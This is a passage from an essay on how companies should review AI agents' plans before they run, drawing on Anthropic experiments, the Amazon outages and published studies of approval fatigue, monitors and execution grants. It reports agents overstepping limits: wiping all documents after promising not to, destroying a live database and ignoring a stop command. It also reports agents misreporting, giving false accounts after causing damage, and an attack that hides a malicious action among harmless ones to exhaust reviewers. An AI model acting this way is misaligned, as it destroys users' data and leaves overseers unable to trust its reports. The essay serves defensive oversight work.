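| Faults caught per day | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Loss prevented per day | £1,962 | £8,400 |

Reviewing everything catches twice as many faults but prevents less than a quarter of the loss, so a manager who judged the reviewer by faults caught would choose the worse policy.

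Selective review prevents more loss when the high-loss plans' share of the total possible loss is greater than the ratio of the two detection rates. Here the share is 92% (£12,000 of £13,080) and the ratio is 21% (0.15 ÷ 0.70). Reviewing everything would prevent more if an ordinary fault cost more than about £8,100, because the many ordinary faults would then account for most of the possible loss.

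The company could also hire enough reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of the 300 plans. If they still caught 70% of the faults, they would prevent £9,156 of loss a day. But the reviewing would take 50 hours a day, so the company would be paying nine more reviewers to save another £756 a day.

Selective review can work even when the sorting is fairly poor. If half of the high-loss plans were mistakenly sorted into the ordinary group, the reviewer would still prevent £4,200 of loss a day. But those misplaced plans would go ahead without human review, so the company would have good reason to improve the sorting.

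### Does attention really fall that far?

The example depends on the assumed detection rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people review single actions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent. Once in each session, the wording of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

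The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, such a low refusal rate for clearly dangerous commands is a serious reason to worry about approving actions one at a time.

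People seem to pay more attention to whole plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those users will have rejected a sound plan because they preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch bad plans. But the gap suggests that asking someone to approve one plan is better than asking them to approve 50 separate actions.

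Turan (2026) simulated the same problem in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, without studying human reviewers. An automated filter scores 125 agent actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

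Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model is useful for showing that an unnecessary review can do harm even when the reviewer decides correctly, because it uses up attention that a later plan may need. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. When the simulated filter referred 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get a malicious one approved 40% of the time.

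### A sorting rule from the older fields

IT departments, process plants and hospitals already match the amount of review to the work. Their practices suggest three routes for agent plans.

| Type of plan | Route | Older practice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable and low-risk | Approve the procedure once, then check a sample | Standard change | Renew a website's security certificate with a fixed script |
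| Most other work that is easy to test and reverse | Automated tests and peer review | Peer review of software changes | Fix a fault in the booking page |
| Hard to undo, or could cause a large loss | A named person approves the plan before work starts | Permit to work, surgical time-out | Delete old customer records |

Requiring peer review of every plan in the middle group would bring back the overload. But when an agent works on a copy, its work doesn't affect the live system until someone installs the result. A colleague can therefore skip the plan and review the finished change, after testing has ruled out the obvious failures.

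As with change tickets, the worst thing a plan could do should count for more than how often similar plans have succeeded. How easily someone could reverse the plan should also count. The agent should not rate its own work.

Reversing an action does not always undo its effects, though. A company can correct a wrong price in seconds but may not recover the money it lost while the price was live. Scale matters too. A mistaken £5 refund is trivial, but an agent that repeats the mistake 20,000 times overnight has given away £100,000. Whether a plan is low-risk therefore depends partly on limits to the number and total value of its actions.

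Software can do much of the sorting by looking for particular actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, for example, describes an agent that can read files without any check. It can also edit files inside the project, because people can review those edits in the project's saved history. Most other actions go to a second AI model, which applies more than 20 rules against actions such as mass deletion, turning off logs and changing shared systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

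Automated sorting makes mistakes. For part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had an AI model label the tools that agents use by what each could do, such as deleting or spending. A simulated ban on one type of action failed to block 14% of the tools that could perform it. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on everyday ones may be lower.

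### What Amazon changed

Amazon confirmed that it made peer review mandatory for access to live (production) systems after an interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. It blamed the interruption on a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The company disputes part of what journalists reported about failures in its systems.

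Amazon's shopping website then had outages in March 2026. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

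NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal Amazon documents, described a 90-day rule requiring two people to review each change to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. The rule reportedly depended on the system, not on whether the engineer had used AI, and Amazon's denial does not clearly cover it. If the report is right, Amazon sensibly sorted changes by how much harm they could do. But two reviewers who relied on the same outdated wiki could both have approved the bad advice. According to the same documents, the outage on 5 March followed a change that someone made outside the formal approval process, so extra reviewers would not have seen it.

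### When advance approval goes wrong

Suppose a company approves a procedure that lets an agent delete files more than 30 days old from any folder called "temp". The procedure works for months. Then the finance team starts keeping unpaid invoices in a folder with that name, and the agent deletes them once they are old enough. Each deletion follows the approved procedure, but the approval assumed that "temp" folders held only files nobody needed, which is no longer true.

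Other approvals are too broad from the start. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing permission for shell commands, which control the computer directly. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A permission written to avoid approving harmless scripts one by one also covers a script that erases the disk.

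Software should not treat repeated approvals as standing permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

Yan's main experiment tested standing rules with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the ten actions that an automated check referred to them, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

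The group with standing rules blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who approved everything individually and 54% for those with the automated check. The difference between the standing-rules and automated-check groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

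This is weak evidence against advance approval, because few people used the rules to decide anything in advance. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless. For example, 88% of the people who approved each action agreed to a phone call to the airport. Yan also assigned some later recruits to the standing-rules group non-randomly. The experiment does show that letting people write rules doesn't guarantee better protection. A rule about "spending money" covers both the taxi that someone asked for and the lounge pass that they didn't, whereas a standard change covers one exact procedure.

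An approved procedure should have an owner and an expiry date. The approval should lapse if the company changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, or if a plan involves a new type of system. A single failure should suspend the approval, because the agent's other plans may contain the same fault.

Sampling can expose a bad procedure before it causes a failure. If a reviewer who would notice any fault checks 60 randomly chosen plans and finds none, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all plans are faulty. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the reviewer would need to check about 300 plans and find no faults.

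### Why two agents are weaker than two people

If a company has one agent write a plan and another approve it, the two agents are likely to share more blind spots than two people would, so this is probably a weaker check than segregation of duties between people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older AI models from different companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

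For example, suppose an author and a reviewer each overlook 20% of possible faults. If their oversights were independent, 4% of faults would get past both. With a correlation of 0.2, about 7% would, and with a correlation of 0.77, about 16% would, so the second agent would add very little. The correlations for reviewing plans may differ from those for forecasting, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

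Using a different model as the reviewer probably helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the problems found by two reviews from the same model overlapped by 52.2%, compared with 37–46% for reviews from different models. The comparison did not measure which problems both reviewers missed.

People are not always independent either, as the three engineers who approved the wrong procedure at Optus showed. Independence also helps little if the reviewer isn't paying attention. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to just under 90%. For routine actions, an AI reviewer may be much better than a tired person. A person's time is better spent on a few plans they can examine properly.

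Anthropic also made its automated check more independent by showing the checking model the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasons for thinking a command is safe. The check did worse when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions. This resembles the problem of the nurse who hears the dose before checking it.

Even so, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as permitted by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history.

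The person who set the task is well placed to say what they meant to allow, but they may not notice an error in their own request. If they gave the agent the wrong customer list, the plan will match the request and still delete the wrong records. When a mistake could cause a large loss, a second person should approve the plan, checking it against a separate record of what the work was for.

### Making one reviewer responsible

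Adding more AI reviewers can also lead each one to leave the difficult part to the others, a problem familiar in the older fields. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with nine-agent teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible with the data the agents had.

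The teams put less weight on safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was only about one point for one of the less capable models, but on a second task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. So a company can't assume that a more capable model will solve the problem.

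Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. The behaviours explained less of the gap on the second task, building a news recommender.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Results improved more when one programmer became the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was on average 26 percentage points higher with a safety lead than with an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy across the software tasks.

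The agents in this experiment were building software, not approving plans, and all of them were Claude models. Catching more sepsis cases also meant spending more money, so the scores partly reflect which goal the agents favoured. But the safety lead ran on the same model as its teammates, so the improvement came from giving one agent a clear responsibility and the power to act on it. A high-loss plan likewise needs one named person who must examine all of it and can stop it, no matter how many other people or agents have already approved it.

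## What an agent plan should state, and what to check when it runs

A person responsible for a high-loss plan needs something in it to check. "Clean up old files" gives a reviewer nothing to compare with the live system. Change tickets and permits address this by requiring specific facts, most of which are also useful in an agent plan.

### Eight fields

| Field | What it should contain | Reason from the older fields |
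|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | The permanent ID, account and environment of everything the agent will change | A permit for "east side of building B" lets a fitter open almost anything |
| Evidence of current state | What shows that the target is as described, with its source and time | Workers have died after relying on a closed valve that leaked and a gas test that was out of date |
| Expected effects | What will be different afterwards, and for whom, in plain words | A ticket that explains the effect on users lets people outside the team object |
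| Other work it may disturb | Jobs, teams and systems that use the same thing | On Piper Alpha, two permits for one pump did not refer to each other |
| Hold points | The step, the condition, and who or what checks it | At the PEMEX Deer Park refinery, a foreman took "each break" to mean only the first |
| Back-out plan | The exact steps, how long they take, and proof that they work | Rogers technicians tried to reach their equipment through the network that had failed |
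| Expiry | A time, and any event that ends the approval sooner | A gas test can run out before the permit does |
| Test of completion | What someone will observe if the work succeeded, apart from the agent's report | Optus monitored a national total that hid failed emergency calls in some states |

The agent can draft most of these entries, but software should fill in the identifiers and current state from the live system, because an agent that has confused two systems will describe the wrong one throughout the plan.

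A plan needs a separate field for expected effects because a command may not reveal them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that someone can approve an exact command without learning which files it will delete.

For other work, the plan should also state what the agent will do if it finds a conflict after starting. *ClashBench* (2026), a test of how agents behave when another job is using something they need, scores whether the agent recognises the conflict, explains it to the user and lets the user decide. These three steps would make a good standing rule.

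The back-out plan should not depend on anything the agent can destroy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found no effective way to undo or correct the result in 42 of 695 cases, sometimes because the agent had removed the means of recovery. Others affected outsiders, as when an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place.

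### A request to delete unused storage

In this hypothetical example, a parcel company asks an agent to reduce its storage bill. The agent finds a volume (a virtual disk) called parcels-eu-2, left over from a test in March. A live volume called parcels-eu-02 holds the tracking records for every parcel in transit. The agent submits this plan:

> Remove unused storage in the Europe account. Delete the old parcels volume, which no server is using, and confirm that the space is free. Risk: low. If there is a problem, restore from backup.

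The plan would read the same whether the agent had picked the unused parcels volume or the live one. A busy reviewer could easily approve it, because each sentence is sensible and there is an unused volume. The backup might be a day old, or might not exist. The completion test wouldn't show which volume was deleted, since deleting either one frees space.

The improved plan looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
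|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | Volume vol-7f3a91, named parcels-eu-2, in the live Europe account. Not vol-7c20de, named parcels-eu-02, which holds live tracking records |
| Evidence of current state | Storage service, Wednesday 10:05: no server attached, last written 3 March. The ticket for the March test lists vol-7f3a91 for removal |
| Expected effects | Test data from March disappears, permanently after 30 days. Customers notice nothing. Saves £40 a month |
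| Other work it may disturb | No server, backup or scheduled job refers to this ID. Billing will use parcels-eu-02 tonight |
| Hold points | 1. After the agent makes a snapshot (a saved copy), a storage engineer opens files from it. 2. At deletion, software repeats the checks |
| Back-out plan | Create a new volume from the snapshot (20 minutes). The agent's account cannot delete the snapshot |
| Expiry | Wednesday 16:00, or as soon as anyone attaches or writes to the volume |
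| Test of completion | vol-7f3a91 is gone, vol-7c20de is still attached, and a new parcel scan appears in tracking. Monitoring software checks all three |

The reviewer should open the storage service separately and look up vol-7f3a91 there. The reviewer should also check that a record the agent did not write lists the volume for removal. The March ticket does, and the reviewer can search it for the exact ID. The date of the last write doesn't show whether a volume is abandoned or used once a year, so the reviewer should ask the team that ran the test.

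The reviewer should also check which volume the snapshot came from. If the agent copies parcels-eu-2 and then deletes parcels-eu-02, the snapshot won't contain the deleted data. The reviewer should also ask whether the agent's account can delete the live volume and, if so, have someone lock that volume first. Finally, the company could block access to the old volume for a month before deleting it, at a cost of £40, and see whether anyone complains.

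Suppose the reviewer approves the plan at 11:00, and the agent is ready to delete the volume at 14:40. Software that the agent cannot alter now compares the approved plan with the live system:

| Condition | Approved | Found at 14:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume ID in the delete command | vol-7f3a91 | vol-7f3a91 |
| Servers attached | None | recovery-3, since 14:32 |
| Last written | 3 March | 3 March |
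| Snapshot | Complete, made from vol-7f3a91 | Complete, made from vol-7f3a91 |
| Time | Before 16:00 | 14:40 |

An engineer has attached the volume to recover a file from the March test. The software blocks the deletion and returns the plan to the reviewer. It would also have blocked the deletion if the agent had looked up the volume by name and put the ID of parcels-eu-02 in the command. Some storage services block the deletion of a volume that a server is using, but an agent with permission to detach volumes could remove that protection by detaching the volume first.

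### Between approval and action

Approving a correct plan does not prevent the agent from applying it to the wrong volume, or prevent the state of the right volume from changing after the review.

An agent may also do something that was not in its plan. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a user describes wanting an agent to stop creating two types of notification. The agent's plan included deleting existing records of those two types, but according to the logs, it then ran a command that wiped all documents. It had just told the user that it would not do anything destructive without asking. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that an agent mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

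Watching the agent is a poor substitute for a check, because the damage can happen too fast. In *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, Baba Aissa (2026) reported that PocketOS, a software company, lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) covered an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

Even when there is time to react, the stop command may not work. A director at Meta saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. She thought the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. An agent can lose or ignore an instruction, so software should enforce hold points.

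Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much a last-moment check helps. They ran 16 operations, such as deleting a file that nothing refers to, on a database while a second program changed the records. They tested each checking method in 3,520 scripted trials. In 45.5% of them, the second program made the planned action unsafe with a change timed to fall between the check and the action. A separate check missed all of these changes. When the database tested the conditions within the same command that carried out the action, no unsafe action went through.

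That timing was the worst case. When changes came at random moments, a separate check just beforehand let unsafe actions through in at most 0.2% of attempts. Without any check, 66% of attempts were unsafe under heavy load. So a separate check provides most of the benefit. Combining the check with the action matters most when one failure would be ruinous or an attacker could time a change.

The designer of the check must also decide which changes should stop the action. Refusing after any change to the record blocked 80% of actions that were still safe, while testing only the stated conditions blocked none of them. But stated conditions cover only what somebody thought of. Zheng and colleagues tried five further hazards, and testing the stated conditions caught none of them. One was deleting an item that another job had just started to use. Refusing after any change stopped three of the five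 but missed this one, because the database kept the list of the item's users in a different table. The researchers fixed this by making the deletion and any new use wait for the same lock.

It makes sense to refuse a rare, irreversible deletion after any change, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. An agent that makes thousands of small updates needs the narrower check.

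The check must also test the right object. In the experiment, a check that tested a similar item instead of the target let unsafe actions through. When the software relied on the agent to state which version of a record it had read, 4.9% of actions were unsafe because models sometimes gave the wrong number. The rate fell to zero when the software tracked the version itself. In the storage example, the software should take the volume ID from the approved plan and not ask the agent for it again.

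A refusal should identify the condition that failed and give its current value. When models received this information, they retried the unsafe action 1.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% when they learned only that the record had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of it. The models were fairly small, and the percentages depend on which cases the researchers chose, so the comparison is more informative than the exact rates.

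Telling the agent to be careful seems to help less. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposed rewriting users' requests so that agents confirm the current state immediately before acting, along with two technical measures. The three measures together cut the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

### Execution grants and fixed limits

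In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose a formal version of this last check. An execution grant is a single-use permission for one exact action. The agent must first propose a fully specified action. Software checks it against the user's request, the organisation's rules and the required evidence, and issues a grant if it passes. When the agent uses the grant, the software confirms that the action, rules and evidence have not changed and that the grant has not expired. It then carries out the action and marks the grant as used in a single step that cannot be interrupted.

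In their example, a user allows a payment to Alice of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The agent proposes to pay 7,500. If it later changes the recipient to Bob, or the approval expires, the software blocks the payment. The company could likewise issue a grant to delete vol-7f3a91 once, before 16:00.

Wu and colleagues work for a security company and tested only a small demonstration. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant produced exactly one payment. This shows that the demonstration follows its rules, but not that grants prevent accidents. The example also ties the grant to a numbered state of the account ledger, so an unrelated payment could cancel it. This kind of strict check blocked many safe actions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

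A grant cannot show that the evidence is true. If someone typed the live volume's ID into the March ticket by mistake and the agent copied it, the ID would match at every stage. A grant also doesn't protect the volume if the agent has another way to delete it, such as an administrator's password saved in a file.

Fixed limits cover some of these gaps because they apply whatever anyone has approved. In a process plant, a relief valve opens at its set pressure regardless of the permit. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend the same approach for agents that operate scientific instruments. They draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. The control system should enforce limits on how far and how fast a motor can move, how long an exposure can last, and which combinations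 of settings are forbidden. It should reject any request outside these limits before it reaches the equipment, and an operator must always be able to take over.

Within those limits, Du and colleagues want each approval to apply to a specific target and change, and software to check it again before the work starts. An agent that remembers a past approval is not allowed to use it for a later action. One of the facility's systems blocks changes to an instrument's settings while a measurement is running, because both need the same single slot. It cannot detect someone moving a motor by another route, so the protection works only if everyone uses that system.

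For storage, a fixed limit might be a lock that the agent's account cannot remove, placed on all live volumes. It would have protected parcels-eu-02 even if the ticket, plan and grant had all listed the wrong ID.

### What 290 reports of damaged files show about approval

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI coding agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval, so nobody looked at the action. In 31, the request for approval did not show what the command would do. Six reports must have involved both problems, since the two figures add up to 111.

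Like the accident reports on permits, these reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Of these, 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused demonstrated harm. Problems with review were only one of several causes. The model made a mistake or followed hostile instructions in 168 reports, and the protections in the surrounding software failed in 218.

Better plans would not help the users with automatic approval, who had stopped reviewing actions, often because they were getting hundreds of requests per session. Commercial products may encourage this choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five products and found that they tended either to interrupt users constantly or to review actions automatically in ways that users could hardly see or control.

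The uninformative requests are easier to fix. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the command run but keeps its changes separate until the user accepts them. The user can then review a list of changed and deleted files instead of guessing what the command will do. The agent can also see the effects of its actions. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

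This is a small test by the system's own designers, but it suggests that people should review effects instead of predictions wherever possible. Reviewing effects does not work for a sent email or a leaked password, so in those cases someone still has to approve the action beforehand.

### Where the comparison with surgery and plant work fails

An agent has only the information its tools return, and a live server and a test server may return nearly identical text. By contrast, a fitter on site can hear escaping gas or notice a tag on the next pipe, and a surgical team can look at the mark on the patient's skin during a time-out. At the Phillips 66 refinery, a contractor's sense of smell gave a better warning than the gas test. For an agent's plan, the closest equivalent to a site visit is for the reviewer to look up the target in the live system. One advantage of software is that it can compare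 long identifiers exactly, thousands of times.

An agent's completion report may also repeat an error in its plan. If the agent has mistaken parcels-eu-02 for the unused volume, it will delete that volume and report that the unused volume is gone. In the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% gave a false account of what had happened. Fitters can make the same kind of mistake, but the issuer is supposed to inspect the site before closing the permit. Du and colleagues similarly want evidence from the system itself, not just the agent's message, before anyone accepts the work as complete.

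The agent's actions are worth checking as well as the final state. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage servers, found that the two checks exposed different risks. An agent might restore a service by a dangerous shortcut, which would appear only in the log of its actions.

Finally, a fluent plan is not evidence of a correct one. Crossings-out on a permit may show the issuer that its author was rushed or confused, but an agent can write a tidy plan whether or not it has understood the system. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent needs disk space, misunderstands the name of a backup folder called "active", and deletes the only live restore points with a valid command that it has permission to run. Its explanation would probably have read well. An agent's stated confidence may not help either. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 87% of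 proposals came with confidence in the top tenth of the scale, and confidence was little better than chance at separating safe actions from unsafe ones, partly because the models could not see the changes that made their actions unsafe.

### Which recommendations rest on tests

| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| Recheck the conditions as part of the action; take versions from the software's own record; explain refusals | Tested with proposals from small models, on scripted cases (Zheng and colleagues) |
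| Hold file changes aside and show their effects | Tested with agents on 11 tasks with hidden damage and 112 routine ones (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Use single-use grants | Tested as software, without agents (Wu and colleagues) |
| Enforce fixed limits outside the agent; judge completion by independent evidence | Advice based on running agents, without a comparison (Du and colleagues) |
| Put all eight fields in the plan; have a person check hold points | Reasoned from tickets, permits and accidents, with some support from reports of agent failures |

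None of these studies tested whether people catch more faults when a plan has the eight fields. A company could test this by putting faults in sample plans, such as a wrong target or a missing backup, then giving some reviewers a short summary and others all eight fields. If the fields raised the share of faults caught from 50% to 70%, about 90 faulty plans in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. The test would also need sound plans, because reviewers might catch more faults simply by rejecting more plans.
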